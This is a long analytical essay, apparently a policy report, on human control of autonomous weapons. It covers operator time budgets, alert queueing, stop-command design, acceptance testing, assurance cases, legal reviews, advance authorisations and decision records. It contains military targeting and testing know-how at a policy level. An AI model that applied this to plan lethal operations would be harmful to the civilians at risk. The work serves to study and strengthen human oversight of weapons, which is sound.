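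The Vincennes shootdown shows how hard it is to draw a design lesson from one disaster. Puscas blames an overly complex display and too much trust in the ship's combat system. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), written with the ICRC, treats it as a case of too little trust, as do Kahn and colleagues. A designer who tried to raise or lower the crew's trust could therefore be correcting the wrong fault. Making it obvious whether an aircraft is climbing or descending would help under either explanation.

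### Uncertainty and missing data

Puscas discusses a proposal to display the probability that an object is a legitimate target, say 87 per cent. She asks whether that is enough to attack, and what the remaining 13 per cent means. The lorry's score of 91 raises the same problem, because the missing nine points might reflect a resemblance to civilian lorries, a possible decoy or a blurred image. The operator should refuse in some cases and look from another angle in others, but she cannot tell from the score which to do.

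The score also covers only the type of vehicle, so the screen should label it that way and not as the probability that the target is lawful. It would help to show how often such scores have been right. If 200 vehicles scored about 91 in trials on dusty roads and 164 of them were military, the operator should know that 82 per cent of vehicles with that score in those conditions were military.

SIPRI recommends that interfaces show estimates of accuracy, with colours to make them easier to grasp. According to Puscas, studies have found that people perform better, and take over from a machine better, when they have information about its uncertainty. But she warns that explanations can add to the workload in combat. An operator with half a minute can use a short warning such as "load not visible", but not a chart of the features that influenced the classifier.

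Missing data are more dangerous when they look like evidence that no civilians are at risk. A blank patch on the map of protected sites may mean that there is no school there or that nobody has surveyed the area. "No people detected" may appear because no one is there or because the camera cannot see them. The display therefore needs different symbols for an area that the sensors searched without finding anyone, an area they did not search, and a result that is out of date. Puscas describes research on interfaces that show the operator messages such as "I do not know" when the software reaches its limits. Examiners can test such warnings by freezing the video unannounced during an exercise and counting how many operators still approve the engagement.

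### Getting a stop command to the weapon

When the operator presses the stop button, the console registers the press, the transmitter sends a command, the munition receives the command and verifies that it came from its own side, and the flight computer turns the munition away. If any of these steps fails, the attack continues. If a light on the button comes on as soon as she presses it, she may believe that she has stopped the attack when the command was never sent. The screen should therefore show separately when the command has been sent, when the munition has received it and when the munition is carrying it out.

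Stopping an attack should also be easier than approving one. A designer can reasonably require two steps for approval to prevent accidents, but a second step before a stop delays the operator when time is shortest. The system still has to verify who sent a stop command, because otherwise the enemy could call off attacks, so engineers have to make that check fast.

A veto only helps an operator who can tell when to use it. The crews in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. According to Puscas, their displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and the crews lacked training for a system that acts unless somebody objects. She cites an army psychologist's conclusion that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

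### A time budget for the lorry

The lorry case has so far treated the radio link as instantaneous. All the figures in this more realistic version are illustrative. The munition can still turn away until 40 seconds after it nominates the lorry. The picture takes 2 seconds to reach the operator, and a stop command takes 3 seconds to arrive and take effect. The operator's real decision window is

40 − 2 − 3 = 35 seconds.

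Operators needed about 25 seconds for their checks on the old screen. Engineers have since put the rear camera and the map of protected sites beside the nomination, and in new trials the mean decision time is 20 seconds. Operators finish 95 per cent of their decisions within 28 seconds, which leaves them at least 7 seconds to spare when they handle one alert. An armed force that planned only for the mean would not know how often its operators ran out of time.

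The operator cannot handle two simultaneous alerts in time, because she would finish the second after about 40 seconds. Two alerts a minute take up 67 per cent of her time. Three take up all of it, so any decision slower than average starts a queue that she has no spare time to clear.

A load of 67 per cent sounds comfortable, but it is not if alerts arrive at random. In that case only a third of them find the operator free. Queueing theory gives the average time that an alert waits before she can start on it:

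wait = λ(m² + s²) / 2(1 − ρ)

Here λ is the number of alerts per second, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the decision times (s is about 5 seconds in these trials, if the times follow a bell curve), and ρ is the share of her time that alerts take up.

| Alerts a minute | Share of her time | Average wait | Average wait plus decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 per cent | 5 seconds | 25 seconds |
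| 2 | 67 per cent | 21 seconds | 41 seconds |
| 3 | 100 per cent | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

At two random alerts a minute, the average decision would come 6 seconds too late. This figure assumes that alerts wait until the operator reaches them. If they lapse after 35 seconds, the queue is shorter, but the operator never decides about some of them. Evenly spaced alerts would hardly have to wait, but a convoy produces many in quick succession. Testing the system with one alert every 30 seconds will therefore give a misleadingly good result.

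For a circling munition, a simple remedy is to have the software hold back each nomination until the operator has finished with the previous one, and start the 40 seconds only when the new one appears on her screen. Some lorries will get away because of the delay. A ship's missile defence cannot delay an incoming missile, so it needs more operators or a decision made in advance.

Counting alerts still leaves out the work of watching the munition and the road between them. SIPRI reports a staffing formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who argued that one person cannot monitor the targets, the surroundings and the machine at once:

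people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Under the formula, one munition with one payload would need three people, and two munitions would need five. In the less favourable version of the lorry case, one operator handled two munitions. The formula is crude, since it gives the same crew size for an empty road and a crowded one, but it shows how far that unit was from a cautious standard. Members of a larger crew also have to share what they know, and the 20-second trials must include the time this takes.

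### If the operator does nothing

An operator may fail to respond because she is satisfied, distracted or injured, or because the radio has failed. The weapon cannot tell most of these cases apart, but the designer has to decide what it does in all of them. Silence prevents a strike that needs her approval but allows one that she can only veto.

Existing weapons show that a safe default is feasible. SIPRI describes robotic sentry guns that detect and track people but pass the decision to a human control centre before firing. Some autonomous weapons also deactivate themselves, cancel the mission or self-destruct in situations outside their programming. For the lorry, the munition should turn away if no approval arrives. Designers also need to plan where it will come down if it is low on fuel, because turning away is not safe if the munition then lands in a village.

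The opposite default is well justified in missile defence, where a ship's crew could die waiting for approval. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun that fires autonomously only at fast incoming missiles and only in open water, where falling debris is less harmful. That justification does not apply to an attack on a lorry, where failing to decide in time usually means only that the target is missed.

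Designers also have to decide what the munition does if the link fails after the operator approves a strike, since she can then no longer cancel it. The munition could require a continuous signal and turn away if the signal stops, which preserves her ability to cancel until the last few seconds. But an enemy with a jammer could then defeat every strike, and commanders would soon ask for a way to switch the feature off. A compromise is to let the approval remain valid through a short interruption, but the armed force then has to accept that the operator has no control during it.

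Some designs let the machine do the routine work and hand over to a human when a decision affects human lives or other values. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a sudden handover can make the human a scapegoat for a badly designed system, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The time budget shows when this would happen to the lorry's operator. If the munition detects a person on the load at second 36, the warning reaches her screen at second 38, one second too late for her to send an effective stop command. The munition should turn away by itself in that case, because asking her to decide would expose her to blame for an outcome she could no longer change.

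### Acceptance tests and the rule of three

An armed force has to test the crew and the equipment together before it accepts the weapon. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose measuring whether people feel in control, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to make the right decision, and whether they afterwards found the team's decisions ethically appropriate. The feeling of control has the same weakness as other self-ratings. Seeding errors for the crew to catch tests their ability to decide more directly. Examiners should count a refusal as a success only if it reaches the munition in time, so that the test also covers opportunity and effect.

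If the operators refuse every seeded error, how much does that prove? If the true miss rate is p, the chance of refusing n wrong nominations without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below p, the examiner needs this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which works out at roughly

n = 3/p.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators approve fewer than 1 per cent of wrong nominations, a test needs about 300 wrong nominations, all refused, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If operators approve one, the test needs about 475. If a test has only 20 wrong nominations and operators refuse them all, they could still be approving up to 14 per cent of wrong nominations in the long run.

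If one nomination in five is wrong, operators have to judge 1,500 nominations to encounter 300 errors, which takes more than eight hours at 20 seconds each. If only one in 20 is wrong, they have to judge 6,000, which takes over 33 hours.

The armed force can divide the test among ten operators, with 30 wrong nominations each, but the result then describes the group. An operator who catches all 30 has shown only that her miss rate is below about 10 per cent. Someone who misses one wrong nomination in 20 still has about a 21 per cent chance of catching all 30, and if her nine colleagues are excellent, the group average would not reveal her higher miss rate.

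The cases must also be independent and varied, because 300 versions of the same bus amount to far fewer than 300 tests. An armed force that wants the 1 per cent guarantee for each of five kinds of error needs about 1,500 wrong nominations. It must also limit how many correct nominations operators refuse.

Few crews are likely to meet a 1 per cent standard, judging by how often even the West Point cadets followed wrong advice. If a crew misses 10 per cent, the armed force can improve the screen, restrict the weapon to places with few civilians or state openly that it accepts this rate. Running fewer test cases until nobody misses one would hide the error rate without reducing it.

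The supplier should not write or run the test, because it has an interest in the result. Goussac and Boulanin argue that states need their own experts or trusted outside evaluators to verify suppliers' claims. They describe the AI Model Arena, a British pilot project of November 2025 that evaluates models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Such a platform can reveal that a classifier mistakes buses for military lorries, but the ministry would still have to test operators using the system to find out whether they catch the mistake.

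### The assurance case

Test results alone do not show that a weapon is ready. An assurance case is a document that connects them to a conclusion. It states a claim, presents the evidence, and gives the argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers use such documents for systems whose failure could kill people. For the lorry munition, the part about opportunity could read as follows:

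- Claim: on supply roads in daylight, an operator who controls one munition can refuse any strike in time.
- Argument: she has 35 seconds, operators finish 95 per cent of their decisions within 28 seconds, the software shows one nomination at a time, and a stop command takes effect within 3 seconds.
- Evidence: the timed trials, measurements of the radio link, a test of the limit on nominations, and the abort tests.

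Writing the argument down shows that the claim covers "any strike", but the trials support it only for somewhat more than 95 per cent of decisions. Closing that gap requires either weakening the claim or making the munition turn away whenever the operator runs out of time. A reader can also see which conditions would invalidate the argument, such as night, a second munition or a slower link.

The case also has to show that all four claims hold in the same strike. If each holds in 95 per cent of strikes, all four hold together in between 80 and 95 per cent, depending on how often the failures coincide. An overloaded operator may fail to understand, deliberate and refuse in time in the same strike, which would put the figure near the top of that range. If the failures were unrelated, it would be about 81 per cent. Four good results from separate test days therefore cannot rule out that as many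 as one strike in five lacked a real human decision.

The people who write assurance cases usually want the weapon to enter service, and they can assemble evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. The armed force can reduce this bias by paying someone outside the project to look for counterexamples and by listing unresolved doubts in the assurance case.

### Legal weapon reviews

Lawyers also examine weapons before armed forces use them. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances.

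This question concerns what the weapon permits, and the answer cannot establish what an operator understood on a particular night. A review can still make a deliberate decision more likely by attaching conditions. Lawyers could approve the lorry munition only for roads away from towns, with one munition per operator and a tested stop function. To do so, they need the trial results as well as the manufacturer's description. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that contracts should require suppliers to share the documents needed for a thorough review.

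Reviewers have no agreed standard for judging the human's role. SIPRI (2021) found that states and experts disagree about what type and degree of human-machine interaction existing law requires. One state's lawyers may therefore reject a ten-second veto window that another state's lawyers would accept.

The scope of the duty is also uncertain because the protocol does not define "new" or "weapons, means and methods of warfare". Goussac and Boulanin note that some military AI may fall outside these terms. Software that only recommends targets could be an example. Public information about the reviews is also scarce. Ukraine reportedly requires a legal and ethical review of technology that it funds or sells to units through Brave1, its state-run defence innovation programme, but has published little about how the review works.

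### Retesting after a software update

An acceptance test applies to one version of the weapon. AI suppliers often update their software continuously, sometimes through a cloud service. After an update, a score of 91 may no longer mean what it meant in the trials. It is unclear when an update makes the weapon "new" under Article 36. Goussac and Boulanin suggest writing into the contract a requirement for repeated assessment as the software changes.

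Better software can lead to more wrong strikes, because operators pay less attention to a reliable system. Puscas reports that researchers call this the automation conundrum. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong and operators miss 10 per cent of those, which leads to five wrong strikes. An update reduces the wrong nominations to ten. Operators now see errors so rarely that they miss 60 per cent of them, which leads to six wrong strikes. A test of the software alone would show an improvement because it would count wrong nominations and not wrong strikes.

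Repeating the full test after every update would be impractical if updates came weekly, so the amount of retesting can depend on which claims the change affects. A new radio protocol requires new link measurements and abort tests. A new classifier affects what the operator sees and how much she relies on it, so it requires another test with fresh seeded errors. A corrected spelling in a menu needs little more than a check that nothing else changed. Someone independent of the supplier has to decide which kind of change each update is, because a supplier in a hurry will be tempted to call every change minor.

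A weapon that keeps learning in the field is harder to train on and test. Puscas points out that such a system learns differently in training and in operations, so operators cannot practise in advance on the version it will become. Test results would also apply to a version that no longer exists. An armed force that wants to rely on its tests has to prevent the software from learning during operations and release changes only as tested updates.

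Wartime pressure makes this design and testing harder. Ukraine's experience suggests that an enemy's countermeasures can cancel an advantage within months. Under Britain's procurement model, the aim is to field a basic version quickly and improve it in use. The goal of the US Replicator programme was to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The US government says Replicator follows Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing, but Goussac and Boulanin found no public account of how the Pentagon reconciles such speed with thorough review.

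### Fatigue, fear and jamming

It is hard to make a test both large and realistic. To present 300 wrong nominations in a few days, examiners have to keep operators busy, but real supervision is often monotonous. SIPRI quotes a Patriot commander who, after the 2003 shootdowns, described "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If each shift brought 20 nominations, one of them wrong, it would take 300 shifts to present 300 wrong nominations.

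Puscas reports that even well-selected and trained operators make more errors the longer they spend on repetitive supervision. Examiners can place some seeded errors at the end of long, quiet shifts and compare the results with those from the busy test. They will have too few cases for a tight bound, but if the crew does much worse on the quiet shifts, the busy test overstates the crew's performance.

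Fear is harder to reproduce, because examiners cannot ethically put operators or civilians in real danger. Noise, lack of sleep and time pressure imitate only some of its effects. It is also hard to predict what mistakes fear will cause. A frightened operator may rush to approve an attack to protect soldiers under fire, or may watch one threat so closely that she misses a family in a farmhouse. Researchers are exploring interfaces that use eye movements or other bodily signals to detect an overloaded operator. Such an interface could hold back target nominations, but testers would have to show that it distinguishes fear from ordinary concentration.

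Engineers can and should simulate jamming, because it can reduce the time available to decide. If interference lengthens the delay in the operator's picture from 2 to 6 seconds and the delay in the stop command from 3 to 9, the decision window shrinks from 35 seconds to 25. The average decision would still be in time, but if decision times follow a bell curve, about one in seven would now come too late. The operator may not notice that the window has shrunk unless the screen shows the new deadline.

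Van Diggelen and colleagues use the term "moral operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably. For the lorry munition, the armed force could define this domain partly by the delay on the link and block new nominations when the delay exceeds the tested limit. This would keep the weapon within tested conditions but make it less useful militarily. Ukraine adopted drones that can carry out part of an attack autonomously because Russian jamming disrupts remote control. Commanders will want such weapons most where a stop command is least likely to arrive. If it cannot arrive at all, the last decision point is before launch.

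## Decisions made before launch

If no stop command can reach a weapon after launch, a person has to make every judgement about its strikes before launching it. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) points out that the weapon's sensors and stored target descriptions later determine when and where each strike happens. The commander's decision therefore covers many possible strikes, most of which will never happen.

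Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, and about whether five strikes by one weapon count as one attack or five. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. The law requires humans to assess attacks, and after activation it is too late to do so. Several rules in the CCW's protocol on landmines similarly apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine. On this reading, the commander has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. She also has to allow for changes she could reasonably foresee.

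Opportunity and deliberation are easier to prove when the commander decides before launch, because she can spend a day on the plan and can refuse to launch. But her understanding is harder to prove, because she has to foresee situations that nobody has yet observed. To prove effect, an investigator has to show that the weapon stayed within the limits she set.

### What the commander has to understand

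In an invented example, a commander wants to send a drone with anti-tank missiles over a stretch of road for six hours. Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, discusses a similar case in *Command Responsibility*. Miller argues that a commander must be able to limit where and when the weapon operates, and must know what it can and cannot do, including how often it mistook civilian objects for military ones in tests.

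The target profile is the stored pattern of shape, heat or movement that triggers a strike. The commander needs to know what else fits the pattern and what it leaves out. For example, an excavator on a low trailer can fit the profile of a tank, and that profile contains nothing about a bus stopped beside the tank. Authorising strikes on tanks in advance is also safer than authorising strikes on lorries, because a lorry may be a lawful target only while it carries ammunition.

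The area, the duration and the number of engagements determine how many chances the drone has to make a mistake. Suppose it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. In the evening, 40 civilian vehicles an hour use the road, so 240 pass during the mission. If the drone has enough missiles for every target it selects, the chance that it strikes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.21.

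| Limits on the mission | Civilian vehicles that pass | Chance of striking at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours from early evening, any number of engagements | 240 | 21 per cent |
| The same six hours, one engagement only | Up to 240 | 8 per cent |
| Two hours after midnight, any number of engagements | 10 | 1 per cent |

The figure for one engagement assumes that three tanks pass on average, at random times, and that the drone recognises 90 per cent of them. The drone therefore usually finds a tank first and uses its only strike on it. A commander who knows the error rate but not the traffic could easily think the evening mission is safe.

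These figures cover only mistaken identity. The commander also has to estimate how many people will be near the real tanks. The calculation also assumes that the drone's errors are random. If the drone mistakes every excavator on a trailer for a tank, and a road crew moves its excavators each evening, the drone will almost certainly strike one. The commander needs to know how the weapon fails as well as how often. The ICRC lists hacking, deception by the enemy and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the causes of weapon failure in war.

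According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out, and an operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Landmines are the main exception, and their record led states to restrict or ban them.

An examiner can test a commander's understanding more thoroughly than an operator's, because a commander usually has time to answer 20 questions before a planned launch, while an operator with a 40-second decision window does not. The examiner can ask what the drone will do if a tank stops beside an ambulance, or which civilian vehicles it tends to misidentify. In exercises, the examiner can also plant errors in the plan, such as a weekly market inside the area or an error rate that testers measured in empty desert, and a commander who still signs the plan fails the counterfactual test.

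### How an authorisation goes out of date

Suppose that scouts count the traffic at 18:00, the commander launches the drone at 20:00, and it stays active until 02:00. A strike just before 02:00 would depend on information that is almost eight hours old. If there is a 3 per cent chance each hour that displaced families start using the road, the chance that they have done so after eight hours is

1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22.

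A commander who accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of such a change would have to let the authorisation expire about an hour and 40 minutes after the traffic count, at 19:40, before the drone has taken off. She needs a new count just before launch and a much shorter mission. The expiry time should therefore be measured from when somebody collected the information, because signing a new authorisation does not update the count.

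Some facts also go out of date faster than others. A map of hospitals may stay accurate for months, a traffic count for an hour or two, and a report that nobody is on the road for a few minutes. The authorisation can last only until the first of the facts that make it lawful goes out of date. In an empty stretch of sea that may take many hours, which is one reason an advance decision about warships is easier to defend than one about vehicles on a road.

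An expiry time needs only a reliable clock on board, so it works even when the enemy jams the radio. A geographic limit is less reliable if it depends on satellite navigation, which an enemy can also disrupt. Testers should check whether the drone stops selecting targets when it can no longer determine its position.

If the radio works, the commander can extend the mission in short steps. Before each extension she reviews new information and confirms that the plan still holds. If she does not reply, the drone stops selecting targets. As with any other approval, commanders can start granting extensions out of habit. A commander who has extended every mission within seconds has probably stopped checking, and an examiner can test this by changing the traffic in an exercise just before an extension is due. The system should also refuse an extension when no new information has arrived, since she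 would have nothing to check the plan against.

Another safeguard is for the drone to hold fire and return the decision to a human when something departs from the plan, such as heavier traffic or people walking on the road. The human then needs the awareness, time and means of intervening that the ICRC requires for any supervision, so the drone has to be able to wait. The drone can also return a decision only when its sensors detect a change. If local commanders agree a ceasefire at 22:00, the road may look the same to the drone, so someone at headquarters has to know that it is active and recall it.

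The commander also has to decide in advance what happens if the link fails. Under Miller's rule, the weapon may keep attacking only if the mission would have been lawful without supervision. The commander therefore has to judge whether the mission needs supervision to be lawful while she has time to think. But the rule also gives her an incentive to declare supervision unnecessary whenever she expects jamming.

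### Does each strike need its own judgement?

ICRAC's conditions would rule out the six-hour mission, even with a good plan, because nobody could respond if a target stopped being legitimate after the planning, as in Sharkey's example. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* similarly holds that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control when someone uses the weapon. It suggests that designers may have to make autonomous systems work at human speed.

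The argument for this view is that planners can set limits only for changes they anticipated. A person who looks at the road just before the strike may notice something missing from the plan. The ICRC (2022) is less strict. It recommends limits on duration, area and scale partly so that humans can exercise judgement about a specific attack, which implies that a sufficiently narrow advance decision could count as such a judgement.

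Merel Ekelhof's work poses a problem for ICRAC's conditions, because many conventional attacks would fail them too. In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 ICRC blog article that gives her own views, she describes an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Her wider research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a package describing the compound and giving its coordinates, the aim point, the recommended weapons, an estimate of civilian harm and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to where the bomb can reach the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite navigation. The pilot typically never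 sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law. Where the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask for approval during the flight.

Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people at different stages, so looking only at the operator gives a false picture. The F-16 case shows convincingly that a pilot's ignorance does not mean that nobody exercised judgement. It gives less support to the drone above the road, because people at headquarters had examined and chosen that particular compound, whereas nobody will have examined the vehicle that the drone selects. The case therefore supports letting someone other than the operator judge the target, but it does not show that judging a class of targets is good enough.

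A defender of ICRAC could also reply that the F-16 strike was poorly controlled. If a family had taken shelter in the compound after the staff approved the strike, the pilot would not have known. This risk is not acceptable just because an air force routinely accepts it, but anyone who wants to ban advance decisions for autonomous weapons has to explain why they would still allow this strike.

### A drone that fires before the operator answers

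In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco imagines a Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and prompts an operator to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone has received neither approval nor refusal, and it fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants.

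Trabucco focuses on the developers, who set the limits of the drone's behaviour, and on the planner who brought it into this operation and authorised it to strike in remote areas. She argues that asking whether the operator had meaningful control is the wrong question.

Trabucco is right that the most important choices were made before launch. Somebody designed the drone to treat silence as permission, and somebody else accepted that for this mission. But an investigator would discover this by asking about the operator. On learning that the operator had too little time and that the unfinished decision had no effect on the drone, the investigator would turn to the people who made those earlier choices. Trabucco could reply that public debate often stops at the operator, and that is a fair criticism of the debate.

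The argument is weaker if it means that earlier choices can make up for the missing decision to strike. Trabucco leaves open whether a developer's decisions amount to meaningful control, and she does not claim that the stages together do. A developer can limit where a drone fires but cannot know who will be in a particular vehicle. Trabucco also argues that requiring a human to approve each strike would cancel the advantage of autonomy. In her example, the armed force would have lost one target by waiting.

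### Directives and delegated command

Two proposals are meant to make the earlier decision deliberate. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) bases hers on the advance care directives that patients write about the treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Her "advance control directive" would record what an autonomous system may do while humans cannot intervene. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down a fast system and speeding up a slow one so that people can follow what it does.

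Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, including the weapon's capabilities and vulnerabilities, the conditions it is fit for, the authorised missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, lines of responsibility, and records for later review. She also borrows a condition from informed consent, under which a commander given only partial information, selected to suit somebody's agenda, has not made a free decision and cannot bear moral responsibility for it.

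Devitt acknowledges the best objection, which also comes from the medical comparison. A great deal of evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways that patients and doctors did not discuss. War is at least as unpredictable, and an enemy deliberately makes it more so. Devitt answers that an armed force can restrict a machine to the few functions for which planning is feasible, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement. This is persuasive for a torpedo sent against one ship, but much less so for a drone above a busy road. Devitt does not report a trial of her proposed method, so nobody knows whether commanders who write such directives foresee more than those who do not.

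*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending mission command to machines. In mission command, a commander explains the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates work out how to carry it out. Machines given a mission this way could in turn divide up the task and delegate parts to other machines.

Hepworth and colleagues give the fictional example of an unarmed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent, the message fails to get through, and the vehicle carries on. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, which is probably a fair description for an ambulance.

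For a weapon, the same sequence would be a failure of control. If the drone expanded its area by 7 per cent and struck a vehicle in the added part, the commander would have lost the chance to refuse, even if they approved the strike later. A limit on force has to hold when the radio fails, because nobody can correct the weapon then.

Hepworth and colleagues would shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences rather than try to predict them, because they say prediction may be impossible. The ICRC's test requires the commander to anticipate every possible strike. A commander could therefore meet Hepworth and colleagues' standard for responsible command without understanding what she had authorised by the ICRC's standard.

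The best defence of relying on decisions made before launch is that no commander predicts every shot her soldiers fire. Miller similarly bases a commander's duties on control of the whole operation instead of each pull of the trigger. But a soldier who receives a broad order still has to judge whether a particular target is lawful, and a court can punish that soldier for firing at a civilian. The commander is responsible as well. When she delegates to a machine, nobody makes that second judgement, so her own has to cover what the soldier's would have covered.

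### Evidence of an advance decision

A signature on a launch order proves little more than an operator's click. But planning usually leaves a longer trail than an approval, with drafts, messages and meetings that an investigator can compare. For the drone above the road, the useful evidence would look like this:

| Subject | Supports a real decision | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A reason for the chosen profile, area, times and number of engagements | The manufacturer's default settings |
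| Intelligence | The source and time of each traffic count and image, with known gaps | A bare label such as "low civilian presence" |
| Alternatives | Why the commander preferred the drone to helicopters or a later hour | Options that staff added after the launch |
| Legal advice | The questions the lawyer answered and the error rates the lawyer saw | Approval of a map without the test results |
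| Recall | Named events that end the mission, and a person who watches for them | "Recall if necessary", with nobody assigned |

If several weapons or tactics would achieve the same military advantage, the law requires the commander to use the one that puts civilians at least risk. Miller's commander compares the autonomous weapon with Apache helicopters, which might be safer for civilians on the road. She may still prefer to keep the helicopters for the towns, where their pilots are better at telling enemy forces from civilians. An investigator can check whether she had such a reason before the launch.

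Changes to the plan are especially good evidence of deliberation. If the lawyer pointed out a clinic and the commander then shortened the area by two kilometres, she changed it for a reason. An unchanged plan may have been good from the start, so investigators should also look at how she treated other plans. Devitt notes that medical directives carry more weight in law after sustained discussion with experts than after a single conversation, and it is reasonable to weigh launch decisions the same way.

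A commander can sign 40 pages written by her staff without reading them, so a decision can be careless even when the file is long. The file should also include her answers to questions asked just before launch, which would show whether she knew what the pages contained. If the drone will have no radio link, the recall entry has to include that fact, and the expiry time is then the only protection against a change that nobody foresaw.

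### When no one has the whole picture

Suppose the commander launches the drone in the early evening and it destroys an excavator on a trailer, killing the driver. The engineer knew that the drone confuses loaded trailers with tanks, but not which vehicles used this road. The intelligence officer knew about the road crew, but not that the drone made this mistake. The lawyer approved the mission based on the average error rate of one in 1,000. A planner moved the start from midnight to early evening to suit the fuel schedule. The commander read a one-page summary that described the risk as low.

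Everyone did their own task competently and passed on information that was correct at the time. But nobody knew that the drone would be looking for tanks on a road where excavators would pass, because seeing this required combining what two people knew. Distributed control, in Ekelhof's sense, existed throughout, even though nobody understood this decisive fact.

Devitt's proposal could reduce this risk because it brings the experts together before the launch. But she expects only the commander who prepares the directive to know the system intimately, while senior leaders receive a summary of its main decision points and limits. That summary is likely to omit links between facts known to different specialists. If a senior leader authorises the launch, they will do so with the least detailed knowledge of the system.

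Someone may still be legally responsible. Miller explains that commanders have a duty to seek out reasonably available information and cannot rely on assurances they should have doubted. A court might decide that the commander should have known about the excavators. That ruling would establish who is responsible for the driver's death, but it would also confirm that she did not know the excavators were there.

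An armed force can make one named person responsible for combining what the specialists know. At a back-briefing before launch, each specialist would state what they had assumed about the others' work, and all of them would review the plan again after any later change, such as a new start time. An examiner can then ask the commander a question that no single specialist could answer, such as which civilian vehicles that use this road in the evening the drone mistakes for tanks. The launch should wait until she can answer.

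## Recording an attack so that it can be checked later

A commander's answers before a launch and the operator's screen, read-backs and refusals are useful to a later investigator only if someone stored them and nobody could change them afterwards. The decision record is the stored data on what the commander and operator saw, did and ordered around an engagement. After a strike that killed civilians, the armed force that keeps this record has an obvious motive to alter it in its own favour. The force also decides how to keep the record, now that the Geneva text no longer requires traceability.

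### What the record has to contain

The most detailed proposal is *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, by two members of ICRAC (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013). It assumes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow weapons that a human operates remotely. To show that a human had chosen each target, the state would record the video and other data on the operator's console, the commands the console received, and a camera view of the console and the operator's hands on the controls. It would also record the identities of the operator and the commander. Each of them could carry a physical key containing an identity code, and the weapon would work only with these keys. The weapon would log its own launches and shots.

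The main record would cover only a limited period, ending with the engagement command. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) extends it until shortly after the command. For the fictional lorry, even this would leave out some of the best evidence, because the careful operator watched the lorry for six minutes before the software nominated it and had 28 seconds to cancel after approving the attack. The record should therefore run from when she first sees the vehicle until the munition hits it.

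| Part of the record | Contents for the lorry | What could stay hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | The picture as she saw it, with its age, the label and the score | A stale or blank image |
| Actions | Views she opened, what she said, her approval and any cancellation, with times | Whether she looked at the load |
| Approval | The munition, the particular lorry and an expiry time | A switch to another lorry |
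| Weapon's log | Receipt of the approval, start of the dive, software version, last image | A dive that began before the approval |
| People | Who operated, who authorised and under what orders | An operator without authority to refuse |
| Other nominations | Everything she refused, or that lapsed while she was busy | An operator who approves everything |

Gubrud and Altmann's record covers engagements, so it would leave out the refusals needed for the counterfactual test. Software engineers have begun to log refusals for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a log that stores every decision to permit, defer or deny an action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists what to record about a human decision: the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, its time and any modifications.

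The record of an approval also has to identify the target that was approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had no permission for that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows that someone's account clicked something, but not that a person approved that email. Similarly, if an operator's click is recorded without its target, software could attach it to a different one, such as the next lorry in the convoy.

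### Turning values into things an inspector can observe

Inspectors also need to know what in a record would count as a failure. In a 2024 doctoral thesis, Verdiesen adapted the Glass Box framework for this purpose. Before deployment, lawyers, operators and others turn a value into norms, and the norms into observable requirements. During deployment, people or software test whether the weapon and its operators meet each requirement. Afterwards a court, an auditing committee or a supervisory body within the defence ministry reviews any violations, and its findings shape the requirements for the next deployment.

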